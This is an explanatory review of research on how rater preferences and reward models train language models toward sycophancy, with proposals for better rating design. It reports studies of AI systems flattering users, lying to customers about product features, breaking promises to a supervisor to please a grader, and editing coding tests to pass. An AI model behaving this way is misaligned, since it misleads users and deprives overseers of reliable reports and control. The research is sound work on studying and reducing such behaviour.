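In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much weaker when the user's moral claim is invalid, as we would hope. An example of such a claim would be a man who had been cruel to his sister insisting that he had done nothing wrong. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and did so more strongly than with valid factual claims. Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against agreeing with invalid moral claims.

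Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like to be agreed with and so teach models to flatter. That seems right for the averages, but the Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and those are the questions most likely to involve a user's feelings. A developer who looked only at the overall gap of 8.6 would miss this.

### How accurate raters can teach agreement

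Even raters who never fall for flattery can teach a model to agree too much. Suppose users are right 90% of the time and raters always pick the accurate answer. When one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, raters pick the agreeing answer 90% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish correct users from mistaken ones will make the fewest errors by always scoring agreement higher. It will then reward agreement even when the user is wrong, which the raters never did.

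Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results that fit it. All five reward models it tested favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, every model favoured agreement more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. The researchers tried to correct this by altering the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse.

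If much of the problem arises this way, more careful ratings of the same prompts won't solve it, because the ratings are already correct. The data would need more cases where the user is wrong.

### The rater's role and instructions

Raters for the three datasets had different tasks. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, people voted for whichever answer they preferred. Community Alignment was built to study differences in values, so its annotators may have considered more than their own reactions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore argue that a preference depends on the rater's situation as well as on the two answers.

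Chatbot Arena voters often judge replies to their own questions. When a reply tells a voter that she was right to stop speaking to her brother, she is judging praise of herself. Job interviewers are in a similar position, and they respond to ingratiation more than people who watch the interview do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data will be most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Their explanation, which doesn't involve vanity, is that someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it, and the person who wrote the belief into the prompt is the rater most likely to hold it.

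The figures for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, since the gap was 23.4 points among real users of the Arena and 3.4 among crowdworkers playing users. The overall figures don't, because HH-RLHF had a slightly larger gap than the Arena. The datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in where the raters live, so it's unclear how much of any difference comes from the rater's role. Community Alignment's overall gap may also be small because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs, which left raters little chance to show a preference.

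The stakes of an issue had no consistent effect either. As they rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. When a question matters more, raters in one setting may become more careful, while those in the other may want more reassurance.

Instructions can produce sycophancy even when no person gives the ratings. Developers often have an AI model score answers using a written rubric, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the rubric rewards a pleasant quality such as supportiveness or empathy. They picked 20 such values that seemed likely to cause trouble and had another model write a rubric for each. Some of the rubrics mentioned agreement even though the request had not. The one for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually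 wrong".

The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores. For each value, they trained one copy on scores from a rubric that favoured the value and another on scores from a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The overall difference was still growing at 1,000 steps, up from 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500.

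The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so the rubrics that favoured the values added only about 2 points. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a human annotator who reads "prefer the more supportive answer" could make the same mistake as the AI judge, whatever mood she is in.

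Sycophancy can also come from the model that writes the answers in the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether models give up correct answers when a user objects, for example by saying "That's wrong!", and found that this habit can depend on which model generated the data.

### The arithmetic of a shared feeling

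Some raters under strain may want comfort and so tend to favour the more comforting of two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how far such a preference could spread through training.

If 20% of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance across all labels rises by the product of the two, 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, 53% of the labels now favor the comforting one.

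The reward model turns that percentage into a difference between two scores. In the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. It would have been zero without the strained raters.

The last step is to train the language model on the scores. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model. The stronger the penalty, the less a difference in score matters. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(gap/penalty). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not specify a penalty. If we set it at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would then give the comforting one 77% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it would do so 53% of the time, the same share as among the raters.

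A 3-point shift can thus grow to 27 points, but only because the raters were otherwise evenly split. Suppose instead that 60% of unstrained raters prefer an accurate answer to a comforting one, and that the strain reduces this to 57%. With the same penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the accurate answer by about 17 instead of 58. A model that began with even odds would still choose it 94% of the time, compared with 98% without the strain. Training amplifies good judgment as well as bad, so a slight bias changes the model most where raters have no other strong reason to prefer one answer.

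Raters who work for the same firm under the same conditions may also make similar choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that this makes the data a less precise measure of the average shift but doesn't change the shift itself. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, the standard formula divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The expected share choosing the comforting answer is still 53%, but the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. The shift is then much harder to detect, and a particular dataset may by chance come out well above or below 53%.

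All of this is a hypothesis, and the values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any annotator's mood, and nobody knows the true values of f, d or the correlation for a real dataset. They predict that annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing material, but only companies with records of individual raters could test this.

Mood research gives some reason to suspect that 0.15 is too high. Large replications found that mood shifts life satisfaction by about 0.15 standard deviations. An effect of that size on the choice between two answers would move an even split by about 6 percentage points, not 15. With f still at 0.20, the average would shift by 1.2 points, and the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.3. Annotators under months of strain might differ from students who have just written about a sad event.

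### When training amplifies agreement

The same formula applies to a preference for agreement from any source. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a model agree with false claims more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and less often if they score lower.

Under heavier training, the few answers with the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreement averages only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favour corrections. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, training with a penalty of 2 lowers agreement to 45%. A weaker penalty of 0.5 raises it to 85%, almost all of it in the charming style. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early stages of training, would expect agreement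 to fall.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model already agrees with the user. Multiplying the odds of agreeing with a false claim by 3.3 raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%. Shapira and colleagues therefore point out that a model that is confident of the facts has some protection even from a biased reward. That protection may be weaker for questions about a quarrel, where a model may find plenty to say on either side.

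Real training runs have had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more inclined to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

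Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a small penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. The penalty is hard to apply because someone has to know when the user is wrong and recognise agreement even when it is only implied. The correction is theoretical so far, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

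### Warmth and accuracy

Rewarding only a kind manner may not avoid these problems. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of advice without changing its verdict, but a model that learns warmth from examples may learn other things with it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small open model to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They trained the models on the rewritten answers, then asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

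The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four kinds of question, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When the user mentioned feeling sad, which didn't change the correct answer, the gap grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the resulting error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests might have noticed nothing.

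The experiment shows how pleased raters could make models inaccurate, but not that they do, since no rater took part in this training. A model may become less accurate even if raters reward warmth and never reward a falsehood, perhaps because warmth and reluctance to contradict often go together in the human writing that models learn from. The researchers compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so the rewriting may also have softened some facts despite the instructions. They don't claim that every method of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy. Examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might teach warmth without doing so.

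### Models that side with their grader

In the cases so far, a model could have picked up habits that please raters without representing who was judging it. Training made some kinds of answer more common, much as tips might make a waiter smile more without his thinking about them. But some models do reason about what will earn a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It examined whether a model follows its grader or its users or developers when the grader rewards one thing and they want another. The grader is an automated process that scores answers, such as a program that runs tests on code.

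The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos, because directly telling a model what the grader wants might make it suspect a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

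An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This tendency changed much less in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders.

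The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But a second experiment suggests the same conclusion. Models that had learned to cheat by editing coding tests also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more closely than the original models did. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

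o3 behaved much like a student who finds out what the mark scheme rewards and writes that, whatever the teacher hoped the class would learn. This isn't ingratiation if ingratiation means trying to be liked, because o3's grader was a program that runs tests and can't like anyone.

Yet the behaviour is poor evidence for the same reason flattery is. Plutarch's test for a flatterer was to change what would please and see whether the praise changed too. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test, and the late version's honesty changed with what the grader supposedly wanted. When it keeps a promise, we learn something about what it expects the grader to reward, but much less about whether it can be trusted.

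A model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance to avoid being modified. The second motive resembles that of a junior researcher who praises the head of his laboratory to keep his job. Højmark and colleagues draw this distinction, but their method can't tell the two kinds of model apart, because both would do whatever the grader rewards.

The comparison with ingratiation would be closer if the grader's scores came from pleased people. A model that complimented users because it had worked out that its reward depended on thumbs-up ratings would be trying to win their approval, even if it had no interest in being liked. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't suggest that the model reasoned about its ratings, and a habit of flattery is enough to explain what users saw.

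The difference would matter to developers trying to correct the fault. If a model only has a habit of giving compliments, they can stop it by rewarding compliments less. A model that tracks its grader would also stop, but it would keep trying to produce whatever the new grader rewards. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what graders wanted, and reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

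## How to collect ratings so that feelings count only where they should

Many people want comfort and advice at once. Suppose a bookkeeper writes to an AI system at eleven at night. Her manager shouted at her in front of three colleagues that afternoon because she had sent him some accounts late. She has been crying since she got home, has about a month's savings, and wants to know whether to resign in the morning.

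One reply says that nobody should put up with such treatment, that someone with her talent will soon find something better, and that she should resign. Another says that it is humiliating when a manager shouts at you in front of colleagues, and suggests that before deciding she sleep on it and find out how long her notice period is and who is hiring. We assume that the second reply gives better advice but the first comforts her slightly more that night.

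### What one score hides

Suppose the first reply deserves 5 out of 5 for comfort and 2 for advice, while the second deserves 4 for comfort and 5 for advice. The second reply wins by 4.5 to 3.5 if comfort counts for half of the rater's overall score, but the first wins if comfort counts for more than three-quarters. The form doesn't record what weight she used, or whether she would use the same one after a night's sleep.

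Other raters may use other weights. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotations record real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If 60 of 100 raters take it to mean comforting and 40 take it to mean informative, the more comforting reply wins by 60 to 40. That split could arise even if all 100 agree about how comforting and how informative each reply is. Ghafouri and colleagues note that differences in values and differences in how people read the question need different remedies. A developer might tailor the system to each person if their values differ, but should fix the question if they only read it differently.

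### Two questions instead of one

A developer can ask the rater separately whether the reply helped her feel better and whether it was right. The developer can then accept her first answer and check the second against other evidence.

People can answer questions like these differently. Some of Swann's students, for example, enjoyed praise without thinking it accurate. But one answer can also influence another through the halo effect, as when cancer patients thought the more optimistic doctor was more compassionate.

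A moderate influence of comfort on her rating can hide a large difference in the quality of the advice. Suppose 40% of her answer to "Was it right?" comes from how comforted she felt and 60% from her judgment of the advice. A cold but sound reply that deserves 1 for comfort and 5 for advice would get 3.4 for being right. A warm but reckless reply that deserves 5 for comfort and 2 for advice would get 3.2. The three-point gap in advice quality shrinks to 0.2, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

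A rater's feelings might affect her answers less if the questions were more concrete, such as "What did the reply advise you to do?" and "What did it tell you that you hadn't considered?" Someone else can compare her answers with the text. If all she can say about a reply is that it was on her side, her high mark for accuracy deserves little weight.

Even without any leak, the developer still has to decide how much each answer should count in training. Separate questions at least make that decision explicit and let it differ between a bereavement and a tax return. But if the kind opening of the second reply calmed her enough to take in the rest, the comfort and the advice produced that benefit together, and neither question measures it.

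### Reminding raters why they feel as they do

A form could also ask raters something like, "Has anything else today affected how you feel?" People often discount a mood once they notice its cause, so a rater who has had a bad morning might stop marking replies down because of it.

Reminders about mood probably help only a little, because moods seem to shift ratings only slightly, and their effects largely cancel out when an annotator compares two replies in one sitting. Reminders may also help least with scores that a good mood has raised, and some raters will overcorrect.

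The reminder could do harm in the bookkeeper's case. She already knows the row upset her, and she needs comforting because she is upset. If the form suggests that her feelings come from her day at work, she may also discount her relief, even though the reply caused it.

The reminder also wouldn't help with the remark about her talent, since the pleasure of that compliment comes from the reply itself. A direct warning might not help either, because banners about sycophancy changed people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Recording the rater's mood before she sees any replies may be more useful. The developer can then check whether mood predicts the scores, without asking anyone to guess how much to correct for it.

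### Raters who are not the person praised

Someone else could read the bookkeeper's message and judge the replies in her place. An outside rater gets no pleasure from reading that she is talented, and may notice that the system has no basis for saying so. In job interviews, ingratiation correlated less than half as strongly with observers' ratings as with the ratings of the people it was meant to please.

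But an outsider can only guess whether a reply comforted her. He might expect the second reply to soothe most people, but if the word "humiliating" hurt her, only she can report it. Replacing her rating with his would remove the best evidence of whether a reply met the half of her request that was for comfort.

An outsider may also know too little to judge the other half. Perhaps this was the manager's fourth outburst this year and she left that out because she was tired. An experienced employment adviser would ask whether it had happened before, but a crowdworker with two minutes per item probably wouldn't.

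What outside raters are told to look for also matters. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the withdrawn GPT-4o update, testers were told before the release to focus on the model's tone and style, but were given no explicit instructions about sycophancy. A specific question, such as whether the model had praised anything it had no information about, might have helped some testers report a definite problem rather than a vague unease.

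For a mixed request, it is probably best to have the bookkeeper rate the comfort and outsiders rate the advice. This also reduces the halo effect, because the people judging the advice were not comforted by the reply. They may still favour a reply that sounds kind, but they have less reason to want what it says to be true. The evidence for dividing the ratings this way is indirect, since it comes mainly from job interviews, which don't involve requests for comfort.

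### Rating again once the outcome is known

The bookkeeper could also rate the reply twice, once that night and once three months later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first rating can go wrong even if she tries to judge only the advice. The value of advice depends on what happens after she acts on it, so an immediate rating rests on a prediction, which the adviser has just influenced. A system trained on immediate ratings can therefore earn higher scores by making people more optimistic, whether or not their prospects have improved.

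Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the consequences of advice before asking them to rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they have a second AI model simulate what the person does next and how it turns out. This model doesn't see the adviser's words when it predicts the result, so its forecast may be wrong, but the adviser's wording can't make it more optimistic.

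The main test used a shopping assistant that could see a full list of product features, which the customer couldn't see. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and had three to choose from. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers became more satisfied while the real value of their purchases fell.

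Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service after choosing, and buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. In the table, real benefit is −1 for an item that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

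| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after choosing (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people were about equally happy with both assistants when they gave their immediate ratings, although customers of the first would have done better on average to buy nothing. With the assistant trained on hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. With the other, there was no significant relationship between immediate ratings and the quality of purchases. Immediate approval may therefore be reasonable evidence about an honest adviser, but it may not be enough to identify a dishonest one.

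Participants in this study tested only the finished assistants, choosing from a short list of questions with prepared answers. The ratings used in training came from another AI model playing the customer. The result is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice, but weaker evidence that hindsight ratings from real people would train a good adviser.

Resigning from a job is also much harder to score than buying a television. A list of features shows whether a screen has 8K resolution, but no list shows how the bookkeeper's life would have gone if she had stayed. Even in the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating. A simulator could supply a guess, but if its estimates make resigning look better than it is, training will favour advice to resign, even though the adviser never influenced the simulator. Liang and colleagues accept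 that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

Real outcomes also involve luck. Suppose resigning at once turns out well for 30% of people in her position and waiting turns out well for 70%. If we compare one person who resigned with one who waited, the one who waited does better 49% of the time, the one who resigned does better 9% of the time, and they tie 42% of the time. Over hundreds of people, the advantage of waiting becomes obvious. But a large sample wouldn't correct for luck that everyone shares. If firms stop hiring that winter, nearly everyone who resigned will mark the advice down, including those for whom it was sensible given what anyone knew at the time.

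Following people for months is also expensive, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Someone whose resignation went badly might be keen to complain, or might never want to think about it again.

A later rating can be a less accurate measure of comfort than an earlier one. If the first reply let her sleep that night, it gave her relief, but after three months of unsuccessful applications she may remember it as hollow. The developer should ask her that night whether the reply brought relief, and use the later rating only to judge recovery.

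After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction only partly provides the benefit of hindsight, because a person can stay satisfied for months with an adviser whose mistakes are never discovered.

### Adjusting scores for tone

A statistician can also adjust raters' choices after they are made. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* reported that adjusting for the length and formatting of answers changed the ranking of AI models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The site began adjusting for tone and emojis as well the following year, as Arena's *Sentiment Control* explains.

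An AI model first sorts the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and is told to ignore the conversation's topic. A regression then estimates how much each tone and each emoji helps win votes. In simplified form, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B equal the difference in strength between the two chatbots plus a bonus for any difference in style. Removing the bonus gives an estimate of how the chatbots would compare if their styles were the same.

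Suppose the regression finds that, all else equal, a very positive tone would win 64% of votes against a neutral one, or odds of 1.78. If a cheerful model beats a neutral one 70% of the time, its odds are 2.33. Dividing by 1.78 to remove the effect of tone leaves odds of 1.31, or a win rate of about 57%.

In the unadjusted votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. After the adjustment, the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, and the plainer Claude-3.7 rose.

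Arena acknowledges that these results are observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. If good models also tend to be warm, subtracting the effect of warmth will also remove some of the credit they earned for real quality, just as subtracting liking from the bakery's ratings removed information about good work.

Warmth is part of the quality of a reply to the bookkeeper. The adjustment would remove the credit the second reply earns for acknowledging her humiliation, so a brisk list of things to check before resigning would rank higher relative to it. A single bonus for all conversations also doesn't account for what people asked for. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena says is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Estimating a separate bonus for each kind of request would help, as long as someone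 can tell a request for comfort from a request for facts, but the bookkeeper's message is both.

Tone may also be the wrong thing to adjust for. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, while a warm style made no significant difference. A calm sentence such as "Resigning would be a proportionate response to his behaviour" could please the bookkeeper greatly, yet the classifier would label it neutral.

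### Checking a claim before counting agreement with it

A checker can deal with flattering verdicts by deciding whether the user's claims are valid before anyone scores a reply for agreeing with them, as the Meta researchers did with their three datasets. The bookkeeper might claim in her message that her manager was wrong to shout at her in front of everyone, that she will find another job within a fortnight, and that she has no choice but to leave.

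The first claim is reasonable, going by her account. The second depends on how quickly firms in her area hire bookkeepers, which someone could look up. The third is false, because she could stay for another month while she applies elsewhere. A reply should gain credit for agreeing with the first claim and lose credit for agreeing with the third. A cruder measure that treated all agreement as sycophancy would penalise the second reply for its sympathy.

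The checker should work from her message alone, before seeing any replies, so that a persuasive reply can't affect the labels. Liang and colleagues keep the adviser's words away from their simulator for the same reason.

This method works only if someone knows the answer. The checker has heard only one side of the row, and a checker who dislikes confrontation may label her complaint valid while another calls it oversensitive. If the label is wrong, training will reward the wrong reply every time. The method can also lead checkers to take people too literally. If she writes "my career is over", the reply "I can see why it feels that way tonight" doesn't endorse her prediction, so it shouldn't lose marks for agreeing with a false one.

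A reply that misleads her with true but one-sided examples, such as five real bookkeepers who were glad they resigned, would also pass the check. So outside raters would need to ask what the reply left out.

### Asking the same person twice

All of these methods assume that a rating expresses a view the rater really holds. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always so. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response: answers from people who have no view but respond because the form requires it, preferences formed on the spot from whatever the rater happens to notice, and answers from people who misread the task.

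To see how common this is, they looked in two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with AI systems, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% were. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and a reworded version of the same request a score of 0.

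Ghafouri and colleagues then compared the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators with the less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, leaving out those annotators should not have moved the average so far in one direction.

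Part of that shift may come from the scale. An annotator who gives almost everything 95 for harm will rarely differ from herself by 15 points, so she will look consistent even if she works carelessly. The filter may then keep strict annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

Mood is unlikely to explain most of the differences between the scores a person gave the same words on different days. If an annotator's scores typically vary by 25 points, an effect of the size found in the large mood replications would move a score by about 4 points, well short of 15, let alone a jump from 10 to 100.

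Difficulty explains some of the cases better. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave inconsistent scores to an identical exchange. They classed 14 as preferences made up on the spot, typically where an answer could reasonably be read in two ways. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But they classed 25 as having no real preference behind them. These included greetings, which aren't difficult, so the annotators may have had nothing to judge. Carelessness can't explain all the inconsistencies either, since some remained among people who passed attention checks.

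A repeated test could show whether an annotator's scores change because of her mood or because some replies are hard to judge. Suppose she rates the same twenty easy replies and twenty hard ones on two days, and reports her mood each time. If mood causes the changes, most of her scores should move in the same direction as her mood, perhaps further for the hard replies, where she has less evidence to rely on. If difficulty causes them, the easy scores should stay the same and the hard ones should move both up and down.

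The bookkeeper might well fail a consistency check, because at night she prefers the reply that tells her to resign and after eight hours' sleep she prefers the other. A developer who discarded her ratings as unreliable would lose both a good report of which reply comforted her and a later, better-considered opinion of the advice. But a rater who prefers the more flattering reply every time would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these checks also can't catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person consistently answers the wrong question.

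Repeating every item would be expensive, but they think a developer could repeat even a small set and learn something about the quality of the rest.

### What developers now ask of their models

A developer also has to tell raters what a good answer to the bookkeeper would be. OpenAI publishes its view in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The company also wanted its models to be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

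OpenAI replaced that guidance on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. On praise, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should not tell people what they think those people want to hear. They may take a side if asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

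In OpenAI's updated Model Spec, comfort now comes mainly under care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI removed or cut back earlier guidance about kindness and loving humanity, which the company counted as style. Kindness is more than style in a reply to someone in tears, so a rater who penalised every warm sentence as decoration would misjudge that reply.

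Mowshowitz quotes the passage closest to the bookkeeper's case. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. In its example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

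By this standard, the reply that tells the bookkeeper to resign fails because it gives her the answer she hopes for and ignores her savings. A reply would also fail if it refused to help with a resignation letter because she would surely change her mind. The reply that suggests sleeping on it does well because it raises what she has overlooked and leaves the choice to her. Outside raters could check whether a reply does both without knowing whether she should resign.

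Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about harder cases. The right answer would be less clear if, for instance, a model had to decide whether to mention her savings in its first message or wait until she is calmer.

Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests the company had already released to measure how well its models follow the Spec. An Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People often want both comfort and advice on such subjects, so a single overall score is likely to be least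 informative there.

The table matches each method to the two halves of a mixed request.

| Method | For judging comfort | For judging advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | Ask the person who needed comfort, that night | Ask what the reply advised as well as whether it was right | Each answer colours the other |
| Reminder of outside causes | Avoid if the distress is what the person wrote about | Small benefit at most, for annotators in a bad mood | People overcorrect, and praise still works |
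| Outside raters | Poor, except for spotting cruelty or empty praise | Good, if they know enough about the situation | They can't feel relief and hear only one side |
| Rating after the outcome | Good for recovery, poor for relief | Good where the result is clear and many people take part | Cost, luck and unknown alternatives |
| Adjustment for tone | Avoid | Reasonable for factual questions | Penalises deserved warmth and misses calm flattery |
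| Checking claims first | Only for reassurance that depends on facts | Good where someone can establish the facts | Misses what a reply leaves out |
| Repeated items | Expect honest changes as distress fades | Good for finding guesswork | Passes raters who are consistently biased |
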